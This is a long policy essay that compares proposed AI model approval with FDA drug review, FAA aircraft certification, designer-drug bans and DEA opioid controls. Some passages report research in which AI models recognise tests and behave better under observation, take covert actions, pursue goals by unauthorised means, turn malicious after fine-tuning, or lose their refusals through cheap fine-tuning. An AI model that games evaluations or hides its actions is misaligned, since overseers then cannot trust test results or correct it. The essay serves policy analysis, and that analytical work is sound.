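Practolol, a heart drug, shows how hard it is to measure the harm done by delaying a drug's approval. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could have saved 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA had allowed it. But British doctors who prescribed it found that it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The FDA was therefore right to worry about practolol, but other drugs of the same type turned out to be useful and much safer, so Wardell was also right that the delay led to deaths.

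Speeding up reviews has risks too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but anyone designing a 30-day review of AI models should take the possibility seriously.

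In some ways delay matters more for AI. A company that waits ten months for the FDA can expect to sell its drug without generic competition for about 13 years. If an AI model leads the field for only six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time, unless the developer can do other necessary work during the review. The review also delays security teams that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. But a bad drug mostly harms people who chose to take it, whereas someone can use an AI model to attack people who have never used it. That would justify stricter approval for models that could help with such attacks, but it gives little reason to delay other models.

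### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because several conditions hold, and that AI did not yet meet them in 2024. They think some of the gaps could close.

Drug regulators approve a clearly defined product. Patients who take a drug all take the same molecule, so regulators can pool reports from thousands of them. An AI developer can alter a model or connect it to new tools, after which old test results may no longer apply. It is also unclear which models should need approval. Governments have often decided this by the amount of computing power used in training. The Trump administration's 2026 framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it does not clearly define either term. Deciding which models need approval is easier than dealing with altered models,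 because a regulator can choose a set of tests and a threshold score, as long as it updates both.

AI most resembles the drug industry in that a regulator can identify the companies. Carpenter and Ezell thought rising costs might leave a few dominant developers, or cheaper methods might let in many small ones. In 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* still names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, followed by a handful of other American and Chinese companies. A regulator could easily keep track of these, but would have a harder time with the many businesses that build products on someone else's model. Those businesses make decisions that affect safety, such as how closely to monitor users, but often lack the information to test the model properly.

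Carpenter and Ezell see one of the worst mismatches in the third condition, measurable risks. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. For example, they know how to measure liver damage, how often it tends to occur, and what it does to patients. Many of the events people fear from AI have never happened, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers often rely on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to do harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

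Testing has improved since then, but models have become better at recognising tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the model behaved better when its reasoning treated the situation as one. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

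A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction r of real cases, recognises a fraction d of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will see it misbehave in only

r × (1 − d)

of their tests. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, they will underestimate the problem tenfold, and running a million more tests of the same kind will not help. Drug trials have problems of their own, but a patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial.

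Tests can still reveal many problems. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier cites British government tests in which leading models pursued long-term goals by unauthorised means. Testers can also measure some abilities fairly directly. A model that breaks into a practice computer network has shown that it can, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be holding back or the testers may not have found the right instructions. So for now, tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a regulator who has to approve releases needs evidence of safety.

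The regulator also has to know that the tests took place. An American drug company must register a drug with the FDA before trying it on people, which makes it hard to hide one trial and report only a second with better results. AI developers can test a model as often as they like without telling anyone. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and grant it under a non-disclosure agreement for one release at a time. A law could largely solve this problem by requiring developers to register each model before testing and hand over all the results.

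Someone also has to stop companies from selling products without approval. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers help with drugs, because few of them will prescribe, sell or cover a medicine that the FDA has not approved. AI has no such network, although large training runs need data centers, whose owners might notice them. Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. An American regulator could forbid companies to offer these models in the United States without approval, but anyone could still download them.

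### Dangers before release

An AI model can do damage before its developer has decided to release it, whereas an unreleased drug usually harms nobody after it fails its trials. Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal the model's weights, and ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or for running the data center that holds the finished model.

Developers also use new models themselves before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warns that a company could use an unreleased model for its own AI research, giving the model wide access to company systems with little outside scrutiny. If the model were untrustworthy, it could affect the training of its successors. A test shortly before public release would come too late to prevent this.

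Drug regulation is a useful precedent for controlling a hazard before its public release. Before 1962, the FDA could block the sale of thalidomide but could not stop millions of tablets from being distributed for research. Congress responded by requiring permission before that kind of distribution. AI models can also spread before public release, as LLaMA did when it leaked after Meta had shared it only with researchers. An AI equivalent of the Investigational New Drug application would require a developer to describe its security and its plans before letting staff or outside partners use a powerful model. Regulators would have to define "powerful" and would probably have to use tests run during training to judge whether a model qualifies.

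The August framework moves slightly in this direction. According to Axios, it limits employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review and calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. By that point, a developer may have been using the model internally for a long time.

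### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration did not want an FDA-style regulator for AI. In March the White House recommended that Congress not create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. By early May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said companies should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

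The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder than that. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The order says none of this authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

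The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and discussed it with selected companies, but did not publish it. Axios learned from people at the meetings that it excludes open models. The framework also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

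A voluntary review is better than none, since government specialists may spot hacking abilities that a developer missed. But the order does not require testing for biological risks or for a model's tendency to deceive people. It also excludes open models, which makes political sense but exempts the releases that nobody can reverse. If the government reviewed an open model before its developer published the weights, it could object in time for the developer to act.

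The White House has since asked for more outside checking. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026), Trump said in September that he would appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but did not explain how it would work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

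### A FINRA for AI

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and reviews its rules.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded by AI companies, with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The body would use a set of tests, perhaps revised every quarter, to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling in the United States, for open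 and closed models alike. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Industry leaders praised the proposal, including Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a version in which the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

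Supporters think a private body could keep up with AI better than a government agency. It could pay enough to attract good researchers, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that it could revise its tests without waiting for Congress to approve funding or for an agency to finish a rule. These are real advantages. Few people know how to test the strongest models, and most of them work for the companies that make them.

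The obvious objection is that the companies would be paying their own examiner. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. They would let companies pay for testing equipment but not for the process that defines "safe". They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulation can have a narrow role under public oversight but cannot replace it. FINRA's own record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the enormous frauds run by Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff.

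A voluntary body would also lack FINRA's power over its members. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business. Hassabis would add compulsion only after the tests had proved effective, and does not say who would decide whether they had. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both think a regulator should eventually have a veto, but Hassabis would develop the tests first. Because the tests are immature, Amodei's agency would often have to decide on weak evidence, but it could at least act if a dangerous model appeared next month.

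### Licensing in disguise

Many critics say that the United States already licenses AI models, whatever the wording of the executive order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It released the model broadly in July, after the administration had agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no developer who saw what happened to Anthropic could still regard the government's requests as voluntary.

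*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get permission to release a model.

OpenAI's behavior is good evidence that the pressure worked, though there is a case against calling this licensing. A company that expects to release several models a year cannot risk a quarrel with the people who can delay the next one, the same incentive that Carpenter and Ezell describe in drug companies. But the framework puts no legal duty on developers and does not cover open models. Officials may also have been improvising in response to one alarming model, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

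That incentive gets the FDA better evidence because companies know which trials they have to run. In June 2026 the American government could block a release but had not told developers what results would satisfy it. Companies in that position have more reason to cultivate officials than to improve their tests. The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in.

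It therefore calls on Congress to write the rules. Its proposed law would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but officials would have to disclose any restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a compulsory permit system with no basis in existing law. Even a statute could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

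Congress has moved toward stronger bills. A House bill introduced in June would have made developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from House members of both parties, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, with a system for testing advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

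The MONITOR Act comes closest to an FDA for AI, and would immediately face the measurement problem. Its regulator would have to approve or reject each model, but Nguyen and colleagues think early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They would rather certify a developer's process and keep monitoring the model than certify a single set of results. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator could block a release over a developer's poor security or incomplete testing long before anyone could prove that a model was safe.

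Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn enough from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to make approval workable later. The FDA developed this way. It began with a 1906 law, gained the power to veto new drugs in 1938, and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. But each step followed a disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has reason to give a regulator the power to block releases now, even though it will sometimes delay a harmless model.

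## Altered versions of an approved product

A regulator approves one version of a product, but the manufacturer keeps changing it, often for decades. Requiring a full review of every change would lead companies to delay improvements, including ones that make the product safer, while requiring none would let a company win approval for one product and sell another. Aviation and drug regulators therefore sort changes by how much they could affect safety and concentrate on those that could affect it most.

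### Changed aircraft

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for safe flight. Manufacturers can make minor changes using an FAA-accepted method, without first sending in data. Nearly all other changes are major, and manufacturers must show that they meet the safety rules.

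The original manufacturer usually gets approval for a major change through an amended type certificate. Other companies apply for a supplemental type certificate, for instance to convert an airliner into a freighter. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost the whole design again, the company needs a new type certificate.

Deciding which standards a changed aircraft must meet is harder. Safety standards get stricter over time, so a design from the 1960s does not meet today's. Manufacturers used to be able to make many changes without meeting the latest standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly altering old ones. The FAA later explained that small changes had added up to aircraft that differed significantly from the originals.

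A change, and the areas of the aircraft it affects, must now normally meet current standards. The FAA can allow older standards if it finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting a current standard would be impractical or add little safety. It must also consider earlier changes, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large change into small ones. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. But parts that the change does not affect can stay at decades-old standards.

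### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, which received an amended type certificate in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of that design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Airlines like derivatives partly because pilots need little new training to fly them. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training, so it had good reason to present the changes as small.

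The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. Designers may allow a major failure up to once per 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a failure that could destroy the aircraft. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

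During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then calculated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed another 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

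Boeing employees had done much of the review on the FAA's behalf. Such delegation is normal, because the agency has far too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), they found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority. AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function during certification.

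Investigators disagreed about whether the rules for derivatives were to blame. The majority staff of the House committee argued that the regulations were fundamentally flawed if the MAX could comply with them and still crash twice in five months. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an all-new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

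The second view is right about MCAS itself. It was new, so it already had to pass review, and it passed because the reviewers misunderstood what it did. But the exceptions for older designs also mattered. The FAA had let Boeing keep an old crew-alerting system on the grounds that a modern one would be impractical, and the pilots on both flights faced a confusing mixture of warnings. The international panel recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

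In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. It also barred the FAA from delegating the review of critical features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. New approvals after 2022 were supposed to require modern crew alerts, but Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX in return for some added safety features. As of August 2026, the eCFR still listed the same exceptions to the rule on changed aircraft as before the crashes.

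### Changed medicines and medical software

After the FDA approves a drug, the company reports changes through supplements to its original application. If a change could substantially affect the drug's quality or performance, the company must wait for approval before selling the altered product. It can make moderate changes immediately or after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and it lists minor ones in an annual report. A new active ingredient needs a new application, however similar it is to an old one. Deutetrabenazine, a treatment for involuntary movements, differs from an older drug only in that six of its hydrogen atoms are a heavier kind, but the FDA treated it as a new chemical.

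This works less well for medical software that its makers retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore let device makers agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the update only if the software is as accurate as before. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. It cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

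A similar plan could suit a developer who often updates a hosted model, but it would be harder to specify what may change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider a version of this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's research centre. They point out that general-purpose models have no single intended purpose to stay within. They know of no technique that can predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A plan would therefore have to rely on testing every update thoroughly.

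### Designer drugs

Boeing and drug companies want regulators to approve their altered products, while makers of illegal drugs alter products to avoid regulation.

Fentanyl is a strictly controlled painkiller. US law originally banned drugs by naming them one at a time, so a chemist who slightly changed a banned molecule had a drug that was not on the list. In 1979 a fentanyl analogue (a close chemical relative) began killing heroin users in California. The government banned it in 1981, and other analogues soon appeared. Congress responded in 1986 by letting prosecutors treat a drug as banned if its structure and effects were substantially similar to those of a banned one. But prosecutors had to prove the similarity in each case, and expert chemists often disagreed.

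Far more of these drugs have appeared since. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had received reports of 166 new psychoactive substances by the end of 2009 and 251 by mid-2012, more than the 234 drugs then under international control. By 2025 the count had passed 1,300.

Some governments began banning whole classes of chemicals. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances that were not already on its lists, defining them by five kinds of alteration to the fentanyl molecule. China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019. In July 2025 President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the American ban permanent.

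The US ban probably discouraged new analogues. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. But China's ban took effect during this period, and traffickers were switching to ordinary fentanyl from Mexico, so it is unclear how much of the fall the US ban caused.

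It did not end the opioid crisis. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 73,000 in 2023, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, before falling sharply in 2024. Nitazenes, a different family of very strong opioids, began to spread in 2019. They were outside the fentanyl class, so governments again started banning them one by one.

In 2016 Britain adopted the broadest definition of all. It banned the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines, so sellers could no longer get around the law by changing the molecule. The Home Office's 2018 review found that shops had largely stopped selling the newly banned drugs, and their use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 2.6% to 1.2% in the first year. But street dealers, who had no shops to lose, took over much of the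 trade, and many homeless people and prisoners went on using the drugs.

Broad definitions also cover harmless products. Some substances in the fentanyl class have little or no opioid effect, and scientists complained that the ban made it harder to study possible treatments for overdoses. The 2025 law is meant to make it easier to get permission for research.

### Fine-tuned models

Most fine-tuning of AI models is useful and harmless. A hospital might adapt a model to its terminology, or a company might train one to write in its house style. But fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

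Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed nearly all refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, with little effect on its other abilities. Anyone with a model's weights can try something similar. Fine-tuning a hosted model is easier to control because the developer can inspect the customer's training data, test the new version and switch it off.

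Fine-tuning can also make a model dangerous by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On one set of questions, it did this about a fifth of the time. A company that tested such a model only for coding ability would have missed the problem, much as the FAA's reviewers missed the wider effects of MCAS.

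The European Union has had to settle a question that Carpenter and Ezell left open, namely when an altered model counts as new.

### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which are classed as having "systemic risk", must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

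The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the original developer makes the changes, they count as part of the same model's life, and the developer's duties continue.

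Compute is fairly easy to estimate, and the high threshold spares thousands of small companies from regulation. The Commission made the threshold proportional to the compute used in the original training because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

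The removal of refusals from Llama 2 fell far below the threshold, although it took away the model's main protection against misuse. Meta reported using about 1.72 million hours of chip time to train the original model, so a modifier would become a provider after using about 573,000 hours, a third of that. Even if a chip cost only $1 an hour to rent, the $200 spent on the modification would buy 200 hours, and reaching the threshold would take nearly 3,000 times as many.

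The criterion also allows the most modification for the largest models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Someone could modify a model of that size with up to 3.3 × 10^24 operations without becoming a provider. That is 33 times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission normally starts to regard a newly trained model as general-purpose.

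In principle, regulators could still act on a dangerous change that used little compute. The guidelines are not binding, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test considers whether the change significantly affects systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a strong argument against a fine.

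In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg criticize the threshold the Commission first proposed. They imagine an organization that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech. If the organization does not count as a provider, it has no duty to assess the new dangers, and the original developer may not know about them. Some changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents, use no training compute. Connecting documents is normally harmless, but Hacker and Holweg would worry if they came from a nuclear regulator.

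The proposal would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or found a major new risk. For companies that want to comply, this is clearly better than counting compute alone, and it costs much less than a full set of safety tests. But it still depends on modifiers to examine their own work honestly, as Boeing's employees were supposed to do.

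A regulator could instead measure how the model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring the original and the altered model on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

d = |C₁ − A₁| + |C₂ − A₂| + … + |Cₙ − Aₙ|

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the original model's scores on n abilities, and A₁ to Aₙ are the altered model's scores. If d exceeds a threshold chosen by policymakers, the altered model counts as new. But a version without refusals would have almost the same abilities as the original, so d would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. They also discuss comparing the two models' answers to individual questions, which would reveal missing refusals if the questions included dangerous requests.

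An AI equivalent of a class ban would define the forbidden versions by their behavior. A law might forbid distributing any version of a highly capable model that no longer refuses to help with biological weapons. The amount of compute used to alter the model would not matter, just as changing the molecule stopped mattering in Britain. Testers could check for refusals quickly, but the law would need exceptions for researchers, and it would make no sense for models too weak to help with a weapon.

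Such a law would probably work best on businesses that host and distribute models, as the British ban did on shops. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, hosts more than two million and could remove versions that break the law. People could still pass copies to each other directly. Anonymous hobbyists are also hard to reach under the AI Act, because it covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

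The more reliable remedy is to assess an open-weight model before release as if someone had already removed its refusals. The Commission's reasoning supports this. It holds modifiers responsible for large modifications because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen their risks, which implies that developers should foresee the risks of small ones. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered version still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI was already hosting, which contributed to the decision to release the weights. But the test measured only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025, and others can keep fine-tuning the same weights for years with better methods.

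## Licensing every holder

Some useful products are dangerous in the wrong hands, however carefully a regulator approved them. Governments therefore often require a licence from everyone who handles them. The United States does this with controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers, and has registered about two million manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and others.

### One tablet's route to a patient

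The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 set up what the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) calls a closed system of distribution. Companies may sell a controlled drug, such as the strong opioid oxycodone, only to other DEA registrants until it reaches a patient.

Each year the DEA estimates how much oxycodone the country needs and sets a national production quota. It divides the quota among the companies that make the chemical. Companies that press the chemical into tablets need their own quotas to buy it.

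The tablet maker keeps its stock in a vault and sells to a wholesaler, which must send a numbered order form or an electronic equivalent. Both companies keep a record for two years and report the sale to ARCOS, a DEA database. A pharmacy then orders from the wholesaler in the same way. The wholesaler must watch for suspicious orders, those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and report them to the DEA. In letters sent in 2006 and 2007, the DEA also told wholesalers that they should not ship such an order until they had resolved the suspicion.

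A registered doctor may prescribe oxycodone only for a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist is supposed to refuse a prescription that looks false. Refills are not allowed, so the patient needs a new prescription each time. But patients do not register, and nobody counts the tablets they keep at home. In federal surveys, about half of the people who misused prescription painkillers had got them from a friend or relative.

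### The opioid failure

ARCOS recorded the oversupply of prescription opioids in great detail. In 2019 the Washington Post, which had gone to court for the data, reported that companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, or about 35 a year for every person in the country. Congressional investigators found that wholesalers had sent 20.8 million such pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,200 people. That is roughly 6,500 pills per resident.

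The quotas did not help, because the DEA raised them as prescriptions rose. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the oxycodone quota grew by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. The law requires the DEA to allow enough for medical needs, and the agency judged those needs largely by what doctors prescribed. Drug companies had been persuading doctors to prescribe more. In 2007 the company behind OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction.

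Wholesalers reported few suspicious orders. The Justice Department found that McKesson, one of the largest, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. Another wholesaler, Masters Pharmaceutical, had a computer system that flagged unusual orders, but its staff often changed or released the orders without reporting them. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters' registration.

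The DEA also made poor use of the reports it received. The inspector general found that the DEA's national database of suspicious orders held reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers, because the others sent theirs to local offices. A pharmacy could split its orders among several wholesalers, each of which saw only its own sales. The DEA could see the pharmacy's total in ARCOS, but it mostly used ARCOS for investigations it had already opened.

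Courts have disagreed about how much of this was the wholesalers' fault. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for three of them, reasoning that they had filled orders driven by doctors who prescribed in good faith. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2025. The judge had a point about doctors, since a wholesaler cannot examine patients, but a wholesaler could see without examining anyone that Williamson was getting too many pills.

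Stricter enforcement sometimes worked. In 2010, 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. State and federal authorities then closed many of the clinics. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues compared Florida with North Carolina and estimated that the crackdown prevented about 1,000 deaths from prescription opioids in under three years.

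But many people who could no longer get pills turned to other drugs. In 2010 OxyContin's maker introduced a version that was harder to crush and inject. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later estimated that for each death this prevented, one more person died from heroin. American heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to more than 15,000 in 2016, and illegal fentanyl then killed far more people. The people selling these drugs had never registered with the DEA, so it had no registrations to revoke.

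### Radioactive sources

Builders use small radioactive sources to measure the density of soil, and hospitals use stronger ones to treat cancer. Someone might put these sources in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. American buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state agency.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly tested this system. In 2007 its investigators obtained an NRC licence for an invented company in 28 days, without anyone visiting the company's premises. They altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them 45 soil gauges. They also applied to Maryland, but withdrew the application when the state said it would inspect the site first.

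The NRC then tightened its checks, but in 2016 GAO reported that one of three new attempts had succeeded. In a test published in 2022, the investigators sent forged licences to two vendors instead of applying for real ones, and both vendors shipped radioactive material. Vendors had to confirm a licence with the regulator only for larger quantities, so a copy was enough for these sources.

### Vetted access to AI models

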